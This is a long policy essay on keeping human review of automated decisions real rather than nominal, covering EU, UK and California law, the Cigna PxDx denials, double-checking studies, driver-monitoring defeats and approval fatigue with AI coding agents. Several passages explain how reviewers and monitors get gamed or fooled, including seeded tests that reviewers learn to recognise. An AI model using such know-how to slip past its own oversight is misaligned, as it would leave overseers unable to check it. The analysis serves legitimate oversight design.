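Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a related problem of proof in October 2026. The four cases before it concerned whether, and in how much detail, SCHUFA must tell people how it arrived at their scores (Janal, 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges rejected a general trade secrets defence and required SCHUFA to explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges also named six appeal courts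 that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The ruling is about information and does not set a standard for human review. It could still help people challenge a sham review, since they need to know how a score works before they can argue that it decided their case. Nearly three years after the EU judgment, the four claimants have no final result, because a court in Dresden must now rehear their cases.

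### The UK version

The UK wrote the word "meaningful" into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

Article 22A in the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR's formal name, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The articles do not define "meaningful" any further.

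What follows from the label has changed more. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it meets the four safeguards in Article 22C:

- it informs people about the decisions;
- it lets them make representations;
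- it lets them obtain human intervention;
- it lets them contest the decisions.

This weakens the incentive to pretend that a human is involved, because an organisation can now admit to automation without giving up the system. Some of the incentive remains, since a nominal reviewer would still spare the organisation the work of providing the safeguards. The incentive is strongest for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, where Article 22B keeps most of the old prohibition. A benefits agency that automated disability claims would have more to gain from a token reviewer than one that automated claims based only on income.

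Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations that declare what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. A minister could use this power to turn part of a functional standard into a prescriptive rule without a new Act, for example by excluding any review process that allows less than five minutes per benefit claim. A minister could also use it to weaken the standard by declaring that one click is enough.

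#### The regulator's draft guidance

For now, most of the detail comes from the ICO. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making, sets out what a reviewer should do and be. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
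- understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria in every decision they make about someone. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

This approach conflicts with the agency's cheapest way of meeting its functional clause, which was to read 1,000 high-risk files carefully and glance at the other 9,000. Under the ICO's criteria, those 9,000 decisions would probably be solely automated. The agency could instead read every file carefully, or it could keep the plan, tell the 9,000 claimants that software had in effect made the decision, and give them the safeguards. The second option would make the agency honest about its process, but, as Green pointed out, many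 people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review.

The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected the ICO's final guidance on automated decisions in summer 2026. However, the contents list of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming".

#### The parliamentary committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

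Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their views and enough time to do so, and that a high hourly target would take away that time.

The committee also called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

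### What happened in deployed systems

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Client advisers could override the result, but reportedly did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Critics of human oversight often treat an override rate this low as proof of rubber-stamping.

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on how carefully people check, so a low rate doesn't prove that they check carelessly. Suppose the advisers never changed a correct result. An override rate of 0.6% could then mean that they caught 70% of the errors of a system that was wrong in about 0.9% of cases, or 5% of the errors of a system that was wrong in 12% of cases. Someone has to measure the system's errors independently to tell which is true.

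The better evidence about Poland concerns the advisers' working conditions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, even if the official procedure allows them.

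The EDPS describes a similar conflict in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper review. Their employer's performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, not their accuracy, which gave employees a reason not to look for errors.

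Another of the paper's examples is weaker. Police officers in Durham, England, often followed the recommendations of a tool that estimated suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but the officers could equally have considered each case and agreed with the tool.

#### Recruitment in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from the ICO's work with employers that use automated recruitment tools, described in *Meaningful human involvement*. These tools typically score candidates on their applications or skills tests. Most of the employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores and select candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

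The ICO's case study shows how human review can exist only on paper for some decisions within a single process. A tool marks each candidate green, amber or red, and the manager is trained to review all the scores. The manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each candidate.

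As with the judges who set bail, only one kind of mistake comes to light, because a bad hire causes visible trouble while a good candidate with a red score just goes away. Managers therefore protect themselves by reading the green applications, whereas reading the red ones mostly protects the candidates. Averages for review time or overrides could completely hide a difference in how carefully managers read the two groups.

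Some employers don't have even a nominal reviewer. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

#### Treating reviewed systems as automatic

The EDPS proposes that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automated and add safeguards as if it were deciding alone. The benefits agency would then no longer be able to count its case handlers as protection merely because they approve each file.

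This would remove much of the advantage of having a nominal reviewer, but the presumption has the same weakness as the standard it supports, because someone has to decide whether reviewers rely "heavily" on the system. Most of the employers in the ICO's study would have said that their reviewers did not. Organisations can also ignore the presumption, since the EDPS offers it as practical advice and not as an interpretation of the law.

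### Does functional wording deserve the blame?

Supporters of functional wording can argue that these sham reviews failed under it, whereas they might have passed a checklist. The manager in the ICO's case study was trained, had access to every application and made each selection by hand. Uber had employees reviewing suspected fraud. Both arrangements would have largely satisfied a rule that demanded only a trained person and a recorded approval, and even the two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the AI Act depends on what the two people do. The ICO and the Amsterdam court could look beyond the procedure to what the reviewers did because the legal test was whether their involvement was real.

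Case law has also made the standard more precise. The guidelines ruled out token gestures, the Amsterdam court applied that idea to real employees, and the EU Court extended the law to a company that supplies a decisive score. In the Verfassungsblog essay *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Schwemer and Koivisto argue that EU law on human involvement still risks being formalistic, and that it remains unclear what makes human intervention legitimate. They suggest bringing the scattered rules together under shared definitions of oversight, intervention and review. Shared definitions would make the law easier to follow, but an inspector could not use them to determine whether anyone had opened the files.

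The larger problem is that the standard is applied slowly and rarely. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but the EU Court did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023. The Dutch authority quotes the researchers Lazcoz and de Hert, who in 2023 called precedents in EU and national courts "scarce". The table shows how long the main cases took.

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
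| Uber and Ola drivers, Amsterdam | Claims in 2020 | Appeal rulings in April 2023 | Between two and three years |
| SCHUFA, EU Court of Justice | Referral from a German court in 2021 | Judgment in December 2023 | About two years from the referral |
| Uber, Dutch data protection authority | Complaint in 2020 | Fine in August 2026 | About six years |
| SCHUFA, German Federal Court of Justice | Earlier claims in the lower courts | Sent back for rehearing in October 2026 | Still open |

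These are only the prominent cases, so they can't show how often organisations use a nominal reviewer without being penalised. However, they indicate that an organisation choosing the cheapest interpretation of its duty today can expect to save money for several years before any ruling against it.

The Uber fine is the largest of these penalties. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, puts it at €824,990,000. A human rights organisation had filed the original complaint with CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger, and that Uber will appeal.

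A fine of that size could change many organisations' calculations, but it is weaker evidence about sham review than it seems, because the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions it punished. That is much easier to prove than that people were involved but did not really check. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports Uber's reply that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. Determining whether that involvement is meaningful would require a new investigation.

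Relying on complaints has limits even where the standard is clear. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action. The accusation covers data protection in general, but if investigations start with complaints, an organisation's risk of being investigated depends on how many the regulator takes up.

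The ICO's recruitment work points to a better method. The regulator asked employers for evidence instead of waiting for a rejected candidate to work out what had happened, and it found the problem even though the standard still lacks a precise definition. This suggests that a lack of inspections does more damage than broad wording, so a drafter who prefers functional wording should provide for inspections in the same law.

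EU authorities may soon test this on a larger scale. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. The most useful records to request would show whether anybody opened the low-scoring applications before rejecting them.

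## How prescriptive duties are followed without real checking

A prescriptive duty requires a specific act, such as a doctor signing, a second person confirming, or a driver holding the wheel. This avoids the argument over what counts as "meaningful" oversight. But an inspector can see only whether someone performed the act, not whether they thought about it, and a person who gains nothing by thinking can usually perform the act without thinking.

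### Rewarding the part of the job that shows

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in 1991. Most jobs combine several tasks, and an employer can measure some of them much better than others. Because time and attention are limited, rewarding a measurable task draws some effort away from the tasks nobody measures. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may raise the scores but spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage.

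The prescriptive clause for the benefits agency requires a case handler to record the document on which each decision is based, and allows seven and a half minutes per file. Suppose the legislature, worried about careless reviews, adds a form that takes five minutes to complete. That would leave two and a half minutes to check the claim, but a careful check takes six. The inspector would get fuller files, but more of the decisions would contain errors.

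The effect of rewarding a measured task depends on whether doing it makes the unmeasured task easier. If it does, the reward increases both. For example, a case handler who must enter the income on the claimant's latest payslip has to look at the payslip, unless the system displays the same figure on the screen. However, they can tick a box marked "I have examined the evidence" without examining any of it.

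### A doctor's signature

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled that duty for certain tests and procedures. A system called PxDx compared each claim with a list of the treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

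At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take doctors about 100 hours. At six minutes each, the length of a careful check at the benefits agency, they would take 30,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at the faster speed.

Cigna's own estimates suggest that nobody read the files because a proper review would often have cost more than a denial saved. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or around $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost even $200, Cigna would have lost money on each denial, so the denials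 were profitable only because the doctor's review cost almost nothing.

The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, though ProPublica did not report that Cigna rewarded them for denying claims. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few of the doctors' mistakes would have led to an appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. After publication it listed four objections, none of which disputed the 1.2-second average, and ProPublica answered them in a later article. Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The chair of a congressional committee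 pointed out that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, but those were denials of requests for approval before treatment, and patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't.

#### What the court made of it

Policyholders sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

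Cigna argued that its process lets doctors review claims and approve or deny them. The judge rejected this on two grounds. The insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and it was unreasonable to read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A California statute also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. On the facts alleged, the algorithm made the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

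Courthouse News reports that the judge dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three plaintiffs also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their insurance claims and they offered none in reply. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

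No court has yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs and mentions nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. Under its proposed timetable, the parties would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

The ruling depended on the verb "deny" in the California statute. Because the statute specifies who may deny a request, a judge could ask who had really done so. If the statute had only required a doctor's signature on every denial, the process described in the lawsuit would have complied.

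### A second person

Requiring two people to check seems obviously better than requiring one. If a careful case handler at the benefits agency catches 70% of errors, and a colleague independently catches 70% of those that remain, together they catch 91%. They would correct 182 of the 200 wrong recommendations each month, compared with 140 for the first handler alone.

The second check takes another 1,000 hours and corrects 42 more errors, or one for every 24 hours of reading. A case handler who trusts a colleague to catch most errors knows that their own reading will usually make no difference to the claimant, so they have even less reason to do it than someone working alone. If both case handlers become less careful and each catches only 40% of errors, together they catch 64%, fewer than one careful person would have caught.

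The best evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1%, received an independent check, in which the second nurse worked without hints from the first. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Among doses that required a double check, those that received one did not have significantly fewer errors.

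Nurses also double-checked 416 doses for which the rules did not require it, and errors were less likely in those cases. They may have asked for help when they were unsure and wanted an answer, although an observational study cannot establish that. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. A 2020 systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues had found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors.

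Adding a second person does not seem to protect against automation errors either. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid had failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

These results are directly relevant to the two-person rule for remote biometric identification in Article 14(5) of the AI Act. The rule requires the two people to verify a match "separately", which seems to be better wording than in most hospital policies. But an automatic log entry can be enough to record that they did so, and two entries a few seconds apart would look the same whether the second officer studied the faces or saw a colleague's approval and agreed. Even two conscientious officers may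 make the same mistake because they see the same blurred image and similarity score, whereas the figure of 91% assumes that their errors are unrelated.

A deployer that wanted a real second check would hide the first person's answer until the second person had given theirs. Article 14(5) does not explicitly require this, though it takes very little effort.

### Hands on the wheel

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Regulators needed a sign that the driver was watching, and contact with the steering wheel was the easiest to measure. UN Regulation No. 79, a steering regulation applied in many countries, requires a lane-keeping system to warn a driver who has let go of the wheel for 15 seconds, and to switch itself off if the warnings continue and the driver still does not respond.

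Tesla's Autopilot also used force on the steering wheel to gauge whether the driver was paying attention. In 2016 a driver using it died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that in about 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The board called steering force a poor substitute for measuring attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

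Drivers soon found ways to produce the signal without touching the wheel. One company sold a weight called the Autopilot Buddy that clipped onto the steering wheel and silenced the reminders, until the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told it to stop in 2018. Holding a steering wheel takes little effort, so the product suggests that people will avoid even easy requirements if they see them as pointless. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Four months later, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the changes had worked.

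Newer rules require more direct checks of the driver's attention. Under UN Regulation No. 171, adopted in 2024, more advanced driver-assistance systems must check where the driver is looking as well as whether their hands are on the wheel. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has needed a camera-based or similar system that warns distracted drivers. Gaze is harder to fake than pressure on a wheel, and a driver who is looking at the road at least has a chance of seeing a hazard.

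People can watch a system closely and still not be ready to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in 2018 with 76 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an obstacle. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. But 21 of them (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had apparently come to expect the car to avoid it.

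Eye tracking could show the benefits agency that its case handlers had looked at each payslip, but not that they had compared it with the recommendation.

### Approval of every step

Ordinary users now face the same problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on a computer. As a safeguard, agents commonly ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. In theory this is very strict, because the agent can do neither without human consent. AESIA's guide recommends a similar safeguard for high-risk systems.

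Anthropic has said that users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they are approving, which it calls "approval fatigue". In March 2026 it reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

Like the low override rate in Poland's employment offices, this figure does not prove that people approve by habit, since most commands from a competent coding agent are harmless. Users may also reject a request because they prefer a different method, so rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous request.

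The more often an agent asks permission to do something harmless, the less reason a person has to read each request. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, one of which would delete something important, and each takes 30 seconds to understand. Reading them all to catch the bad one would take an hour and 40 minutes. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions, and the deletion was among them, reading them all would take five minutes.

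Users' behavior as they gain experience fits this account. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening. This may be better oversight or may just be more convenient, since the figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time. A law that required approval of every action would forbid this change.

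Developers have responded by reducing the number of permission requests. Anthropic said in 2025 that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where it could do little damage, had cut these requests by 84% in its own use. The confinement protects people even when they aren't paying attention, at least from harm that it can contain.

### California's rule on automated dismissals

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies a prescriptive duty to decisions about people's jobs from 1 July 2027 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The law covers "automated decision systems", defined broadly enough to include any software that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation and materially affects people. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies on it "primarily",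 a human must corroborate the decision.

The table lists the law's main requirements separately. The last column is an inference about how an employer could meet the wording of each one at the lowest cost, and a court might not accept every entry.

| Requirement | Type of duty | A cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely solely on the system | Prescriptive in effect, since it demands some other input | Have a manager confirm each decision |
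| Direct a human to corroborate a decision based primarily on the system | Prescriptive act, with "corroborate" left undefined | Have the manager look again at the data the system used |
| Do not use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading | Functional | Give the reviewer little time or evidence with which to find fault |
| Describe the employee's own data on request, in a "meaningful, objective" way | Functional | Send a short standard description |
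| Give the employee a separate written notice with four specified contents | Prescriptive | Generate the letter automatically |

The law is weakest on what evidence a reviewer may use. It lets the human corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, or with other relevant information such as personnel files and witness interviews. The word "or" makes the other information optional. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for two hours. A supervisor can open the same log and record that the data support the decision. This confirms that the system added up the idle time correctly, but it would not reveal whether the scanner was broken or the worker was helping an injured colleague.

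CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers shortly before the signing, gives a stricter interpretation of the duty, in which a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. This is good advice for a cautious employer, but the law lists these only as sources that the supporting information "may include".

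#### How the duty became weaker

Earlier versions of the bill required more. According to an analysis of one draft, the California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)*, the duty applied whenever an employer used an output "to assist" in a decision, and the reviewer had to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information. By June the duty applied only to decisions that relied "primarily" on the system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), but the reviewer still had to conduct an independent investigation. The signed law requires corroboration instead.

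The June version would also have given workers a copy of up to 12 months of the data behind a decision, but the signed law gives them only a description. Business groups had argued that the bill would impose heavy compliance costs on even the smallest employers. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, the year before.

The change of verb affects what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer told to investigate a dismissal may look for reasons why it is wrong, while one told to corroborate it looks for supporting evidence, and a system that flagged a worker will always have some. The standard letter then has to state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

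#### What an employer risks

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a real investigation takes five hours and costs $300 in a manager's time. Considering only the penalty, an employer would save money by skipping the investigation unless it expected to be caught more than 60% of the time. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. Penalties for 300 sham reviews, at one violation each, would total $150,000 even if the authorities found all of them.

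Employees cannot sue under the law themselves, as the legal scholar Robin Feldman, quoted by SmarterArticles, points out. The law's text gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, who can seek punitive damages and legal fees as well as the basic penalty. One employers' lawyer told the *Guardian* that the new laws "have teeth", but their effect will depend on how many cases these public offices, which have other work to do, decide to bring.

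One provision makes evasion harder. Once somebody has shown that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This removes much of the advantage of keeping poor records. But an employer could still offer a click and a time stamp for every dismissal as evidence, and the text does not state how long the reviewer must take, what training they need or whether they may report to the manager who wants the worker dismissed.

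#### The privacy agency's definition

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has written a more demanding description of the human's part. Its regulations on automated decision-making apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three conditions for involvement. The reviewer must:

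- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The conditions on knowledge and authority are functional because they describe what the reviewer must be able to do. The condition on review requires an act but doesn't specify how much of it. It still closes the gap in SB 947, because the reviewer must consider other relevant information. A supervisor who only reopened the scanner log would probably not meet this condition.

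Under the privacy regulations, enough human involvement exempts a tool from the rules, which National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. This gives businesses the same reason to overstate the reviewer's role as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Under SB 947, however, an employer that relies primarily on the system must notify the employee no matter how good the review was, so it gains less by overstating the reviewer's role. The employer can still claim that the system was only one factor among several, but it must prove this.

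SB 947 leaves the privacy regulations in force for businesses already subject to them. If an employer covered by both wants to use the exception in the regulations, it needs a reviewer who analyses other evidence and can refuse to dismiss. That reviewer would easily satisfy SB 947 as well. The employer's cheapest option is to train a manager for an hour, write the authority into the manager's job description and add a checkbox confirming that the manager considered all relevant information. Neither SB 947 nor the regulations include a number that an inspector could use to show that this confirmation was false.

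### What prescription does well

Vague wording would not have stopped most of these reviews from becoming formalities, and prescriptive wording has advantages that are easy to overlook when a rule has failed. The most practical is that it is easier to enforce. If California had required doctors to spend at least one minute on each denial, a spreadsheet showing an average of 1.2 seconds would have been nearly enough to prove a violation. Cigna's doctors could have waited out the minute without reading, but 300,000 denials would then have taken 5,000 hours, eliminating much of the saving from not reading. A time limit can therefore weaken the incentive to fake reviews even when it can't ensure real ones.

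A precise rule also helps a reviewer who wants to do the job properly. If the law set a limit of eight files an hour, a case handler could cite it to a manager who demands 20. A requirement of "meaningful review" is harder to use, because the handler has to argue over what it means with the person who appraises them. A precise rule helps only if it covers something the manager decides, such as workload, and if the reviewer can safely complain. SB 947 doesn't cover anything the manager decides, but it protects complaints reasonably well because it forbids retaliation against any employee who alleges a violation. This should protect a supervisor who reports being told to corroborate everything, as well as the worker facing dismissal.

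Prescriptive duties work best when the required act protects people even if whoever performs it gives it no thought. A week's delay between a decision and its effect gives a claimant time to object, even if nobody at the agency uses the week to reconsider. A dismissed worker learns from SB 947's notice that software was involved and whom to contact, whether the letter is automatic or handwritten. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) makes it harder for an officer acting alone to use facial recognition to track a former partner, because a second person has to put their name to the search. This holds even if the second person is poor at comparing faces.

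A drafter can test a proposed act by asking whether it would still help if the person did it without paying attention. A required delay, a notice or a second person's name would still do some good, but a signature meant to show that a doctor has weighed the evidence would not.

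## Rules that make careful checking pay for the reviewer

A law or technical standard can change reviewers' incentives by giving them more errors to find, more time to find them, a reward for finding them, or more protection when they reject an output. Requiring a signature or a minimum time per file barely changes those incentives.

### Bonuses on planted errors

Yin and colleagues plant errors to avoid the rising cost of paying for accuracy. In each case, with probability ρ (rho), the employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one whose correct answer it already knows. A reviewer who corrects a planted error earns a bonus, b. Reviewers know ρ and b, but they must decide how carefully to check a case before they know whether it contains a planted error.

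A rational reviewer increases their effort until the next bit of effort costs as much as it earns:

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, q′(e) is how much the next bit of effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that effort burdens the reviewer. The AI's error rate does not appear in the condition, so the reviewer's effort stays the same however accurate the AI becomes.

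If q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, as before, and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the condition becomes e = ρ × b. A seeding rate of 2% and a bonus of 35 then give an effort of 0.7, at which the reviewer catches 70% of errors. The employer pays only for the seeds that the reviewer catches, so the expected cost is 0.02 × 35 × 0.7 = 0.49 per case.

| Expected payment per case for an effort of 0.7 | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.2% of cases |
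|---|---|---|
| Reward for every correct decision | about 35 | about 350 |
| Bonus for every seeded error caught | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A prize for each real error corrected would cost the same, but with seeded errors the employer already knows the right answer, and reviewers don't run out of errors to find when the AI improves.

In this simple case, seeding 1% of cases with a bonus of 70 costs the same as seeding 10% with a bonus of 7. In practice, reviewers who dislike risk will value rare, large bonuses less than frequent, small ones, but frequent seeds take more time to prepare and read. If the benefits agency added 200 seeded files a month to its 10,000 real ones, case handlers would need another 20 hours to read them carefully.

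Seeds could improve the work even without a bonus. With them, a careful case handler would find an error about once in 36 files instead of once in 71. If the AI system made a tenth as many errors, the case handler would find one about once in 66 files with seeds and about once in 714 without.

Yin and colleagues found that their method reduced the budget needed for the same statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. However, the reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses as the model assumes, so the results are not evidence of how people would respond.

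The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct output, and this assumption would be a problem at the agency. If every recommendation is either "grant" or "refuse", a case handler could collect all the bonuses by overriding every file unread. With these numbers, that would earn 0.7 per case for no effort, while careful reading earns 0.49 and takes effort worth about 0.25. The agency would have to attach a condition to the bonus, such as naming the document that proves the error, or deduct money when case handlers override recommendations the agency knows to be correct.

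### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded errors to keep baggage screeners alert. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows an image of a whole bag that isn't there. After responding or letting the bag pass, the screener sees a message saying it was a test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out what a TIP system must do:

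- It must not warn screeners that a false image is coming.
- It must tell them afterwards whether they caught it, and also when they raised an alarm but it had projected nothing.
- It must record results for each screener and be able to keep them for at least 12 months.
- If it shows whole false bags, its library must be large enough to make it unlikely that a screener will see the same one twice within 12 months.

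National authorities must check that the images are realistic and the libraries are up to date. The UK government approves libraries for UK airports and lists the approved libraries in *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2023).

The EU rules attach no bonus to these tests, but screeners have their certification at stake, which they must renew at least every three years by passing an image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. The regulation also protects the attention of cabin baggage screeners by normally limiting them to 20 minutes of uninterrupted image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen.

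Laboratory research gives another reason to expect seeds to help. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a follow-up published in 2007, volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. Seeds might therefore help even conscientious reviewers, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

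Seeds don't guarantee good screening, though. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. US checkpoints already used TIP at the time. The attempts also tested body scanners and physical searches, so the figure does not show how well the X-ray screeners performed.

#### Seeds that reviewers recognise

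If reviewers could recognise every seeded case, they would have no reason to make any effort on real ones. Yin and colleagues show that effort on a real case depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be seeded. If that probability fell from 2% to 1.6%, effort would fall from 0.7 to 0.56.

Disguising seeds is difficult even with specialised software. In a 2022 study by Robin Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged that about a third of the TIP images they saw contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic situation.

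For AI oversight, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These are the hardest to spot, because they are genuine AI errors. The agency could take them from claims it lost on appeal, although those would include only the kinds of error that claimants notice. It could also create errors by altering the AI system's output. The created errors don't have to look exactly like real ones, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading.

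#### Seeds that nobody withdraws

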